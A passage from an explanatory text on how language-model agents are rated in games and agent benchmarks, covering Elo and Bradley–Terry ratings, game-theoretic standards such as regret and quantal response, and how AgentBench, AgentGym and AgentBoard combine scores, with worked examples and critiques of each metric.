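In GTBench, everyone starts at 1500 and K is 20. If two new players meet, the winner gains 10 points and the loser drops 10. If a player rated 1400 beats one rated 1600, the expected score was only 0.24, so the winner gains about 15 points. These are the ratings from 2024, rounded:

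| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Breakthrough | Blind auction | Kuhn poker | Liar's dice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1554 | 1667 | 1582 | 1480 | 1677 | 1592 |
| Llama-3-70b | 1372 | 1669 | 1524 | 1625 | 1695 | 1577 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1580 | 1576 | 1514 | 1442 | 1459 | 1514 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 1590 | 1398 | 1533 | 1415 | 1374 | 1462 |
| Llama-2-70b | 1479 | 1320 | 1484 | 1522 | 1485 | 1458 |
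| Mistral-7B | 1440 | 1339 | 1362 | 1516 | 1310 | 1393 |

Llama-3-70b's average Elo rating of 1577, just behind GPT-4's, doesn't show how much its performance varied by game. It came first in three of the five games and last in tic-tac-toe. By the Elo formula, it should take about 32% of the points against a 1500-rated opponent at tic-tac-toe and 75% at liar's dice.

Elo ratings also depend on the order of the matches, because each result changes the ratings that the next prediction uses. This makes sense for people, who improve or decline, but less so for a model that stays the same. Costarelli and colleagues therefore use the Bradley–Terry model in GameBench, which gives each agent a fixed strength β:

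P(i beats j) = e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j))

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the player strengths that make the observed results most probable. The fit uses all matches at once, so their order doesn't affect the scores as it does in Elo. The curve relating strength difference to win probability has the same shape as Elo's, and one unit of strength (β) corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

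The model can also compare agents that have never played each other by multiplying odds. If A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. The model then puts A's odds of beating C at 9 to 1, a 90% chance. This is useful when matches are expensive, but it assumes that a single number can describe each agent's strength.

### GameBench's games and human player

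GameBench's nine games are *Air, Land and Sea*, *Arctic Scavengers*, *Are You the Traitor?*, *Codenames*, *Hive*, *Pit*, *Santorini*, *Two Rooms and a Boom* and *Sea Battle*. Costarelli and colleagues wanted the games to cover six kinds of demand, including hidden information, bluffing and cooperation. They excluded games with published strategy guides or online forums about how to play better. GPT-4 still knew the rules when asked, and the researchers could not confirm that it had never read strategy advice about the games.

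They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone and with two aids. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason before it moves. Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which they could use only with GPT-4, has the model predict the results of possible moves and search among them. In the overall ratings, every game carries equal weight:

| Player | Overall rating (2024) |
|---|---|
| Human | 1.76 |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought | 0.16 |
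| GPT-3.5 with chain of thought | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 with RAP | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.48 |
| Random moves | −0.50 |
| GPT-4 | −0.89 |

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the human would beat GPT-4 with chain of thought 83% of the time, while plain GPT-4 would beat the random player only 40% of the time. The paper attributes GPT-4's low rating to Sea Battle, where it says the model lost every match. But the paper's tables show that GPT-4 averaged 0.20 in Sea Battle. It scored 0.00 in Air, Land and Sea, where it also had an extreme rating of −7.38.

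A rating like −7.38 comes from a weakness in the method. If an agent loses every match, lowering its estimated strength always makes the results more probable, so the best fit would be minus infinity. The software has to stop at some finite value, which can affect the average over all games. Costarelli and colleagues accept that one game should not count so heavily, and suggest more robust averages or separate scores for different kinds of reasoning.

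The human player in GameBench was one of the benchmark's creators, joined by a friend for Codenames. The player was instructed to skip the two social-deduction games, Are You the Traitor? and Two Rooms and a Boom, yet the ratings table gives the human 1.92 and 1.70 in them. The table of average scores has human results for only five games. In Santorini, one of the five, the human scored 0.43 and the random player 0.56, but these scores aren't directly comparable because the two faced different opponents. GameBench shows that one person who knew the games well could usually beat the models of 2023, but it doesn't establish how well people play in general.

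### Floors, cycles and changing pools

If an opponent is so strong that every agent gets the lowest score, the results can't rank the agents. GTBench's tree search opponent caused this problem, called a floor effect, in four games. A very weak opponent causes the reverse problem, because every agent wins. In *ChessArena* (2026), 13 models played more than 800 games of chess. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to random play. Games against Maia-1100 alone would probably separate these models poorly, but games between the models can still show differences.

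Using opponents of varying strength can solve this. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft, then tested it against a range of other programs, mostly written by people. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written programs, but over the full range of opponents it was clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, which came second. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37% and 39%.

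Cycles are harder to fix. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the round. With 20 troops and three battlefields, consider these players:

- A sends 10, 10 and 0.
- B sends 5, 5 and 10.
- C sends 12, 0 and 8.

A beats B on the first two battlefields, B beats C on the last two, and C beats A on the first and third, so no ranking can describe the results correctly. If each player instead won only 70% of matches against the player it beats, Elo or Bradley–Terry ratings fitted to equal numbers of matches per pair would be the same for all three. They would predict a 50% win rate for every pair, when the actual rates are 70% and 30%.

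The example also shows how a rating can shift when the pool of players changes. If each player wins 70% of its matches against the next one in the cycle, all three average 50%. Suppose someone then enters a copy of C, which wins half its matches against the original. B, which does well against C, rises to an average of 57% and A falls to 43%, although neither has changed how it plays. Something like this can happen in a public arena when several teams submit agents built on the same model.

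Even without cycles, a rating measures an agent's strength only relative to the other players in its pool, so an agent rated 1600 in GTBench may be much stronger or weaker than one rated 1600 elsewhere.

### MindGames and the Kaggle Game Arena

Newer arenas involve more agents and more matches. In August 2025, Google's data-science platform Kaggle launched the Game Arena, where models play each other at chess and other games. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a plan for more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess exhibition, but the ranking came from separate games, at least 40 per pairing, according to the organisers quoted by Chessdom.

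Poker and the social-deduction game Werewolf followed in early 2026. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf on January 22. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that they led all the rankings. Newer models have since replaced both.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) presents an arena that hosted a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games of Colonel Blotto, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, Codenames and Secret Mafia. The organisers rated the agents with TrueSkill, which estimates each agent's strength and how uncertain that estimate is, and can handle teams and games with more than two players. For the final stage, they froze the agents and reset the ratings.

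Qwen3-8B, a small model that the team In2AI trained with reinforcement learning, was the overall winner in the first three games, finishing ahead of prompted GPT-5 in the division open to all models. The same trained model also won the division for small open models. Its rating was 38.0 in the first division and 34.2 in the second. The difference may be partly due to chance, but it is what one would expect if ratings depend on the pool of opponents.

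Of the top three teams in the small-model division, In2AI led in Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma, but RLGaming had a higher rating in Codenames (28.2 against In2AI's 26.6). In the prisoner's dilemma, the player who finished with the most points received +1 and everyone else received −1, so finishing first mattered more than earning a lot, as in MAgIC.

Some of the ratings depended heavily on opponents' mistakes. In Codenames, an illegal clue immediately ended 38.6% of the final-stage games. Opponents' illegal clues ended 34 of the 69 games that In2AI's agent played. In Secret Mafia, RLGaming's top agent made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while opponents made errors in 129, and 61 games ended in an opponent's forfeit. Games that ended early averaged fewer than three turns, compared with the normal 8 to 12.

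The organisers therefore consider the Colonel Blotto and prisoner's dilemma rankings fairly informative, but say the Mafia ranking mostly reflects which agents survived other agents' errors. Their rule of thumb is not to treat a ranking as a measure of strategic skill if both more than about 30% of games contain errors and games that end early typically stop before half their expected length.

For future tests, *MINDGAMES* provides a frozen set of opponents, with three agents for the first three games and four for Secret Mafia. Only the new agent's rating changes, so later additions can't shift the scale. However, developers can tune an agent to beat these opponents, which is the usual weakness of fixed opponents.

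### How well rankings agree across games

*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in an arena called DECE. Eurogames are strategy board games in which players build up resources and compete for limited opportunities, usually with several ways to score. The ten games range from Splendor and Azul to Brass: Birmingham and Ark Nova. Twelve entrants, each a model combined with a harness, played 480 three-player matches. Every entrant appeared 12 times in each game, with seats balanced.

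The main score is the share of opponents that an entrant finishes ahead of, with half credit for ties. Finishing second of three therefore scores 50%. For the table below, the baseline programs played separate matches, six per game, against two language-model agents each time:

| Player | Average | Best game | Worst game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol in OpenCode | 75.6% | Century and Burgundy, 87.5% | Splendor, 54.2% |
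| GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex | 75.4% | Brass and Ark Nova, 95.8% | Five games, 66.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max in Qwen Code | 70.2% | Carcassonne, 91.7% | Ark Nova, 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DSH | 60.4% | Carcassonne and 7 Wonders, 66.7% | Seven games, 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra in Codex | 50.2% | Brass, 79.2% | Azul, 33.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus in OpenCode | 16.0% | 7 Wonders, 41.7% | Century, 0% |
| Tree search | 44.6% | Brass, 83.3% | Wingspan, 0% |
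| Hand-written rules | 10.0% | Splendor, 50.0% | Four games, 0% |
| Random moves | 0.8% | Brass, 8.3% | Nine games, 0% |

To test whether strength carries over from one game to another, Zhang and colleagues ranked the entrants on nine games, compared this ranking with the results in the tenth, and repeated this for each game. On average, the nine-game ranking put 83.9% of pairs of entrants in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.664 and ranged from 0.489 to 0.862. Entrants that are strong in some of these games therefore tend to be strong in the others, but not always. For example, GPT-5.6-Terra looks average overall because it does well in Century, Brass and Ark Nova and badly in Azul, Harmonies and Carcassonne.

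This agreement may be weaker among more varied games. All ten Eurogames involve long-term investment and offer several ways to score points, and none allows the players to talk. The result therefore can't show whether a good Ark Nova player is also good at bluffing or negotiation.

The twelve entrants' scores must average 50%, because one player's gain in rank is another's loss. If all of them improved equally, their scores would stay the same. The baselines provide an outside reference. Random play, which rated above plain GPT-4 in GameBench, almost never finished ahead of a 2026 model. Tree search, against which the 2024 models scored −1 in small board games, finished ahead of its opponents less than half the time. This is partly because the models are better and partly because the games are harder for the search program. With 1,000 simulations it can nearly solve tic-tac-toe, while a match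 of Ark Nova typically takes 473 decisions.

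## Play compared with a game-theoretic standard

Game-theoretic standards depend less on the pool of players than ratings do, because they compare an agent's choice with the best choice available in the game. The main ones are best response, Nash equilibrium, regret, Pareto efficiency and exploitability.

### Five standards in a small game

In a stag hunt, two hunters each decide whether to go for a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which one can catch alone. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, use these payoffs (the agent's comes first):

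| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 8, 8 | 0, 7 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 7, 0 | 5, 5 |

A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If the partner hunts stag, the agent's best response is to hunt stag too, which earns 8 instead of 7. If the partner hunts hare, the best response is to hunt hare, which earns 5 instead of 0.

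In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The players are in equilibrium if both hunt stag or both hunt hare. In a third equilibrium, each player hunts stag with probability 5/6, which makes the two choices equally good on average.

Regret is the payoff a player loses by not choosing a best response. If the agent hunts stag and the partner hunts hare, the agent's regret is 5 − 0 = 5 and the partner's is 8 − 7 = 1.

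An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Only the shared stag is Pareto efficient, because both players prefer it to the other three outcomes.

A win rate does not capture most of this. Two stag hunters tie and so do two hare hunters, although the stag hunters each earn 3 points more. A hare hunter who meets a stag hunter wins 7 to 0, but would have earned more by hunting stag too.

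Exploitability applies most naturally to zero-sum games. It measures how much more an opponent who knew the agent's strategy could gain by playing the best response than it could gain against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper has an exploitability of 1 point per round, because scissors beats it every time. The earlier scripted opponent that favours rock has an exploitability of only 0.3. Always playing paper beats this opponent on average, so an agent can be easier to exploit than the player it beats.

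To calculate a language model's exploitability, researchers would have to estimate how often it makes each move in each situation. That is feasible in Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. Duan and colleagues don't report exploitability for GTBench, so GPT-4's good result against tree search in Kuhn poker could reflect sound play or a weakness in that opponent.

An agent can also reach a good outcome with a poor strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models in an auction where honest bidding is the best response to any rival bids. In the classic single-item version, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Over 30 trials per model, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. But one model bid its true value every time, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, though it usually came close. These small errors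 didn't change who won, but they could if two bidders valued an item almost equally.

### When an equilibrium is the wrong target

In the stag hunt, both players can choose an equilibrium strategy and still do badly. If one aims for the stag equilibrium and the other for the hare equilibrium, they earn 0 and 7. If a benchmark scores agents by their distance from a single equilibrium, an agent that picks the other will look irrational. The designers can also get the calculation wrong, as a 2026 audit found in one benchmark.

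Equilibrium play may also fail to exploit weak opponents. For example, a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors equally often gains no advantage against an opponent who favours rock.

The p-beauty contest shows the same problem with more players. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to p times the average wins. If p is 2/3, the only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. But if the others choose at random, their average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all reason this way and choose 33, the best guess is 22. Someone who picks 0 against players who think only one or two steps ahead will probably lose.

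Economists call these steps levels of reasoning. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, and a level-1 player responds to level-0 players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses the beauty contest and a public goods game to test whether language models choose as people do. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that reasoning models can find the equilibrium in games with a clear solution but struggle when they must infer what others are thinking. A score based only on equilibrium would reward finding the solution and could miss the ability to infer others' thinking.

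Repetition can create new equilibria. In a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Now suppose that another round follows with probability δ, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Cooperating earns 3 per round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total on average. Defecting earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if:

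3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2

If the chance of another round is at least 50%, conditional cooperation is an equilibrium. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, and the theory alone doesn't determine which an agent should play.

### MAgIC's rationality score

One of the seven ability scores in *MAgIC* is rationality, which Xu and colleagues calculate from two games:

Rationality = (rounds of betrayal / all prisoner's dilemma rounds) + (rounds of lowest investment / all public good rounds)

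This sum could reach 200%, but the reported scores range from 5.2% for Llama-2-70B to 78.1% for GPT-4-turbo, so Xu and colleagues presumably averaged the two shares.

The prisoner's dilemma half of the score can give the better player the lower mark. In one of MAgIC's three-player settings, everyone gets 3 points if all cooperate and 1 point if all defect. Otherwise defectors get 5 and cooperators get 0. Suppose the two opponents cooperate until someone defects, and then defect for the rest of the five rounds:

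| Agent's strategy | Agent's points | Each opponent's points | Share of betrayals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 | 4 | 100% |
| Cooperate while the others do, but defect in the last round | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 17 | 12 | 20% |
| Cooperate while the others do | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 15 | 15 | 0% |

The agent that always defects scores 100% but earns the fewest points. The second agent earns almost twice as many points and also wins the match, but scores only 20%.

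The best argument for the metric is that defection dominates in a single round. The prompt also announces that there will be five rounds. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so a selfish player defects. If everyone expects this, cooperating in the fourth round can't lead to cooperation in the fifth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, implies that selfish players who are certain of each other's rationality will defect throughout.

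The weak point is the assumption that opponents are certain to defect. If they might cooperate for a while, defecting early can lose the points from several rounds of cooperation, and MAgIC's GPT-4 opponents did sometimes cooperate. Xu and colleagues print a match in which GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated once and then defected four times. It won with 15 points, against 5 and 10 for its opponents, but five rounds of mutual cooperation would also have given it 15.

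The averages also conflict on which model played better. With the prompting method that makes a model consider each player's view, GPT-4 won 76.2% of its prisoner's dilemma games and GPT-3.5-turbo won 52.4%, but GPT-4 earned fewer points per game (10.6 against 11.6). Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 made more rational decisions, which is true only if winning games matters more than earning points.

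The prompting method also raised rationality scores by 13 points on average, but its instructions recommend the behaviour that the metric measures. The instructions for the prisoner's dilemma include "defect before others plan to do it", and those for the public good game include "your total investment should be the least to win the game". The higher scores may therefore come from following these instructions rather than from better reasoning.

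Low investment isn't always the selfish choice either. A sample setting in the paper multiplies the common pool by 3.5. With three players, each coin invested then returns about 1.17 coins to every player, so the investor makes a profit. Holding back still helps an agent finish first, because the other players receive their 1.17 coins without investing. Elsewhere the paper lists multipliers only from 1 to 3, so it's unclear whether the experiments used 3.5.

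### Regret and efficiency in GTBench

Duan and colleagues measured regret in two GTBench games, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the opponent. GPT-4 had the lowest regret in the blind auction, but CodeLlama-34b had lower regret than GPT-4 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers read the matches and found that CodeLlama was much more likely than GPT-4 to testify against its partner instead of staying silent. They suggest that training on human preferences may have made GPT-4 give more weight to morality or the joint result, but they didn't test this.

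The scoring rule makes CodeLlama's advantage almost automatic. Testifying always has a regret of 0, while silence has a regret of 1 or 2. Five rounds of mutual silence, the best joint result, therefore give a total regret of 10, while five rounds of mutual betrayal give 0.

In the earlier five-round example against tit-for-tat, an agent that cooperates until the last round earns 17 points and has a total regret of 8. An agent that always defects earns 9 and has a regret of 0. These regrets are misleading because the rule judges each round separately, as if changing a move would not have changed the opponent's later moves. Comparing whole strategies reverses the result. The constant defector could have earned 17, so its regret is 17 − 9 = 8, while the other agent's is 0 because no strategy earns more than 17 against tit-for-tat.

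Regret suits the auction better because the score is for a single bid. Suppose an agent values an item at 10 and its rival bids 5. With whole-number bids, the agent's best bid is 6, which wins the item at a profit of 4. Bidding 8 also wins but reduces the profit to 2, so the regret is 2. Bidding 4 loses the item and earns no profit, so the regret is 4.

However, the code printed in the paper mistakenly treats a bid exactly one above the rival's as a loss, so the perfect bid of 6 also gets a regret of 4. This affects only one bid per auction and may not have changed the ranking. Even with correct code, a sensible bid can have high regret and a careless one can have low regret by luck, because an agent can't know its rival's bid in advance.

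Duan and colleagues use low regret as a sign that play is close to a Nash equilibrium. But an equilibrium requires every player to choose well given what the others do, so one model's low regret isn't enough to show that play is close to one.

They also examined Pareto efficiency. In the negotiation game, two players divide peppers, strawberries and cherries, which they value differently. Most agreements gave both players substantial value, but Llama-2-70b and CodeLlama sometimes accepted unfair divisions. GPT-4 and Mistral tended to hold out for better terms and had trouble reaching agreement. The chart of results includes only completed agreements, so it doesn't show what players lost when talks failed. Pareto efficiency also doesn't measure fairness, since giving everything to a player who values every item is Pareto efficient.

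Duan and colleagues describe the rise in joint rewards over the rounds of the prisoner's dilemma as a Pareto improvement. A higher total isn't enough for that, because a Pareto improvement must leave no player worse off. Moving from mutual defection (1 and 1) to one-sided betrayal (5 and 0) raises the total from 2 to 5 but lowers one player's reward from 1 to 0.

### A model of noisy choice

Language models often vary their choices when they see the same prompt several times. A test that asks only whether a model plays the equilibrium treats a small, occasional mistake much like a large one. Quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, instead assumes that players choose better options more often but not always. In its usual form, the probability of choosing option j is:

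p_j = e^(λU_j) / (e^(λU_1) + e^(λU_2) + … + e^(λU_n))

U_j is the average payoff from option j, given that the other players also choose noisily. The parameter λ measures how precise the players' choices are. If λ is 0, players choose at random. As λ grows, they choose the best option more reliably, and the result approaches a Nash equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose each player cooperates with probability q. Defecting then earns 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q more than cooperating on average, so q must satisfy:

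q = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 + q)))

If λ is 1, the solution is about 0.23, so players cooperate 23% of the time.

If all payoffs double to 10, 6, 2 and 0, the advantage of defecting becomes 2(1 + q). A λ of 0.5 then gives the same equation as a λ of 1 did before, because 0.5 × 2(1 + q) = 1 + q. An agent that cooperates 23% of the time in both versions would therefore get a λ of 1 with the original payoffs and 0.5 with the doubled ones. Values of λ from different games can't be compared directly unless the games' payoffs are on the same scale.

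### Reasoning depth in 22 models

Jia and colleagues combined noisy choice with levels of reasoning. Their model assumes that a player's level k follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ. A level-k player expects the others to be at lower levels and chooses with precision γk. Doubling the payoffs halves γ but leaves τ unchanged, so they use τ to measure reasoning depth.

They tested 22 models on 13 one-shot games, with 30 trials per game. There were three versions each of a competitive game, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, plus a sequential game, two games with uncertain payoffs and a signalling game. The prompt showed the payoffs, told the model to maximise its own number and asked only for its choice. GPT-o1 had the highest τ in six games, GPT-o3-mini in seven and DeepSeek-R1 in five, including ties. These are some of the results:

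| Model | Competitive | Competitive, high stakes | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.74 | 4.31 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.31 | 2.09 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.60 | 1.44 | 2.40 | 2.56 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.43 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 1.36 |

The two competitive games can be used to check whether τ is a stable measure of reasoning depth. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, gives all the payoffs. The high-stakes game doubles every payoff except two 8s, which become 15 instead of 16. A stable τ should hardly change between the games, but it fell from 3.60 to 1.44 for QwQ-32B and from 1.43 to almost 0 for Granite. Perhaps the models reacted to the larger numbers, or 30 trials were too few for a reliable estimate.

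τ is also a limited measure of reasoning depth. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is best at every level above 0, so frequent defection takes only one step of reasoning. The model behind τ cannot describe an agent that deliberately cooperates, and fits such an agent no better than random choice does.

The same happens in the stag hunt. Against a random partner, hunting hare earns 6 on average and hunting stag earns 4, so a level-1 player prefers hare. Higher-level players expect even less stag hunting, so they prefer hare too. An agent that always hunts stag would earn 8 with a partner who does the same, but it again fits no better than random choice. Jia and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 does well in these games because its training favours mutual benefit. But in both games, the choices that fit a high τ give up the best joint result.

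In the games with uncertain payoffs, each model sees two possible payoff tables and the probability of each. The first option is best in both tables, whatever the other player does, so a model can choose it without reasoning about uncertainty. Several models share the top τ of 4.225 here, which shows only that they found this option.

Jia and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step. In the basic competitive game, this raised Claude 3 Opus from 1.13 to 4.26 but lowered GPT-4o from 1.54 to 0.51. In another game, taken from research on people, 17 of the tested set-ups had a higher τ than the human players. The researchers caution that this is only one game and that results might differ in live interaction, where players can respond to each other.

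Finally, they gave the models personas and reported that traits such as sex and religion affected τ. The evidence for this is weak. About 30 of the 484 effects they estimated (22 for each of 22 models) passed the usual 5% significance test, and about 24 would be expected to pass by chance.

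## Success rates and partial progress

In most practical tasks an agent has no opponent, so researchers can simply check whether it reached the goal. Its success rate is the share of tasks in which it does. This number is easy to understand, but it doesn't reflect partial progress, and success rates from different kinds of tasks are hard to combine.

### AgentBench's eight environments

AgentBench scores only three of its eight environments by success rate. The last column of the table below gives the average score across all the models Liu and colleagues tested in 2023.

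| Environment | What the agent does | Test problems | Score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Answers questions or changes files in a Linux terminal | 144 | Success rate | 10.8 |
| Database | Reads or changes tables with SQL commands | 300 | Success rate | 13.0 |
| Knowledge graph | Looks up facts in Freebase, which has over 45 million entries | 150 | F1 | 13.9 |
| Card game | Plays Aquawar | 20 | Wins and damage | 12.0 |
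| Lateral thinking puzzles | Asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange story | 50 | Share of key plot points found | 3.5 |
| Household | Does chores in ALFWorld | 50 | Success rate | 13.0 |
| Web shop | Buys a product that fits a description | 200 | Match with the description | 30.7 |
| Web browsing | Chooses the next click or entry on a web page | 177 | Share of correct steps | 11.6 |

The other five scores all allow partial credit, each in its own way. F1 combines precision P, the share of the agent's answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct answers that it found:

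F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a question has four correct answers and the agent gives two of them and nothing else, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

In the web shop, the score is the fraction of the customer's requirements that the product meets. Suppose a customer asks for a shirt with two attributes, two options (size and colour) and a maximum price. A shirt that is the wrong size but meets the other requirements scores 4/5 = 0.8, although the customer may have no use for it. Buying the wrong type of product lowers the score further.

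In web browsing, Liu and colleagues score each step separately because even the best models of 2023 completed fewer than 10% of whole tasks. GPT-4 got 29% of steps right. If it had a 29% chance of getting each step right, it would complete a five-step task only 0.2% of the time. Its 32% score in the database environment, by contrast, is the share of whole tasks it completed.

### How AgentBench combines the scores

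A plain average would give too much influence to the web shop, where most models score high. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each score by the average in the last column of the table, and then take the mean of the eight results. For GPT-4, this gives:

(3.93 + 2.46 + 4.23 + 6.21 + 4.74 + 6.00 + 1.99 + 2.50) / 8 = 4.01

The scale is set so that the average model of 2023 scores 1, which means GPT-4 scored about four times the average. Liu and colleagues keep the weights fixed so that later models can be scored on the same scale.

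The method replaces one imbalance with another, because models did so badly at the lateral thinking puzzles that one percentage point there counts almost nine times as much as a point in the web shop. A perfect agent would score about 10.1, and more than a third of that would come from the 50 puzzles. The puzzle scores also depend on another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which checks whether the agent has found each plot point.

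This can change the ranking. Claude Instant has a higher overall score than Google's chat-bison (1.60 against 1.39) but a lower plain average (19.7 against 20.5). Claude Instant leads overall because it scored 12.6% on the puzzles, against 4.4% for chat-bison.

The weights also affect one of the paper's conclusions. Vicuna-13b and Llama-2-13b share a base model, but Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations between users and OpenAI's models. Vicuna-13b has the higher overall score (0.93 against 0.77), which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that high-quality training data of this kind makes better agents. However, Llama-2-13b would lead by 0.88 to 0.74 without the puzzles, while removing only the card game would widen Vicuna-13b's lead to 1.06 against 0.56. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the conclusion, though it may still be right.

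### AgentGym's test set and training method

AgentGym includes the household, web shop and science tasks of earlier suites, and adds mazes, the word game Wordle, crafting Minecraft items from text recipes, and database questions. Xi and colleagues score agents by success rate in most environments, but use the environment's own reward in ScienceWorld and in BabyAI, where an agent moves through a grid of rooms.

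The test set, AgentEval, covers its environments unevenly. Four of them (the web shop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and the BIRD database) have 200 instructions each, or 800 of the 1,160. WebArena and the five tool environments have only 20 each, so one answer changes the score for that environment by five percentage points.

The stored trajectories come from strong models such as GPT-4-Turbo and from crowdworkers. AgentTraj is the basic set, and AgentTraj-L extends it to 14,485 trajectories.

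Their training method, AgentEvol, starts with a language model (Llama-2-Chat-7B in the main experiment) and works as follows:

1. The model learns to imitate the trajectories in AgentTraj.
2. The resulting agent tries a larger set of instructions, once each.
3. The environments score the attempts, and only those with full reward count.
4. Xi and colleagues add these successes to AgentTraj and train the agent on the combined set.
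5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, for four rounds in total.

In each round, training maximises the average of r × log π(τ), where τ is a trajectory, π(τ) is the probability that the agent produces it and r is its reward. Since r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, failed attempts add nothing to this objective, and the agent learns to repeat successful ones.

The larger set of instructions seems important. When the agent practised only on the instructions from step 1, it reached 70% in the web shop instead of 77%, and 49% at crafting instead of 65%. Learning from failures as well did not help, as a version that compared successful and failed attempts reached 75% in the web shop and 58% at crafting.

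Xi and colleagues compare AgentEvol with an agent that imitates all of AgentTraj-L. These are some of the results from 2024:

| Environment | Test instructions | GPT-4-Turbo | Imitation of AgentTraj-L | AgentEvol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | 200 | 15.5 | 73.5 | 76.5 |
| ALFWorld | 200 | 67.5 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 200 | 14.4 | 74.5 | 38.0 |
| Crafting | 100 | 77.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
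| Maze | 25 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Wordle | 25 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| Film questions | 20 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 |

AgentEvol did not improve the agent's score in the maze or in Wordle, where it was 12% both before and after. Perhaps the agent succeeded too rarely to have much to learn from.

GPT-4-Turbo had no such training in these environments. After training in the web shop, a small model can beat it there by 61 points and still do much worse in the maze. The web shop result therefore shows what training in an environment can achieve, but it doesn't establish which model is the better agent in general.

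### What an average over unlike tasks can say

Xi and colleagues publish no overall average for these experiments, which cover 11 of the 14 environments. There are at least two reasonable ways to calculate one:

| Method | GPT-4-Turbo | Imitation of AgentTraj-L | AgentEvol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every environment counts equally | 62.7 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| Every instruction counts equally | 42.0 | 58.2 | 54.4 |

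GPT-4-Turbo ranks first when all environments count equally and last when all instructions do, because many of its best results are in environments with only 20 or 25 instructions. Both methods are valid, but each involves a choice about how much different tasks matter. Weighting environments equally treats film questions and household chores as equally important. Weighting instructions equally gives the average result for an instruction drawn at random from the test set, which is useful only if someone's real work contains a similar mix of tasks.

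An average is more informative when one model leads in almost every environment. GPT-4 came first in six of AgentBench's eight environments, so it would lead overall under most sensible weightings of them. Separate scores are more useful when models have different strengths.

Scores on the same task can vary widely between benchmarks. On the web shop task, GPT-4 scored 61.1 in AgentBench, where the score measures how well the product matches the request. GPT-4 succeeded in 39.0% of tasks in AgentBoard, and GPT-4-Turbo succeeded in 15.5% in AgentGym. The metrics, models, harnesses and test instructions differ, so these results can't show how much each contributes to the gap.

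### AgentBoard's progress rate

AgentBench's partial credit for plot points and product matches applies only to particular environments. Ma and colleagues use one measure of partial success for all nine of AgentBoard's tasks, a progress rate that runs from 0 to 1 and comes in two forms.

The first suits tasks in which software can compare the current state with the goal directly. If s_i is the state after step i, g is the goal and f measures how well they match, the progress rate after step t is:

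r_t = the highest value of f(s_i, g) in any state up to step t

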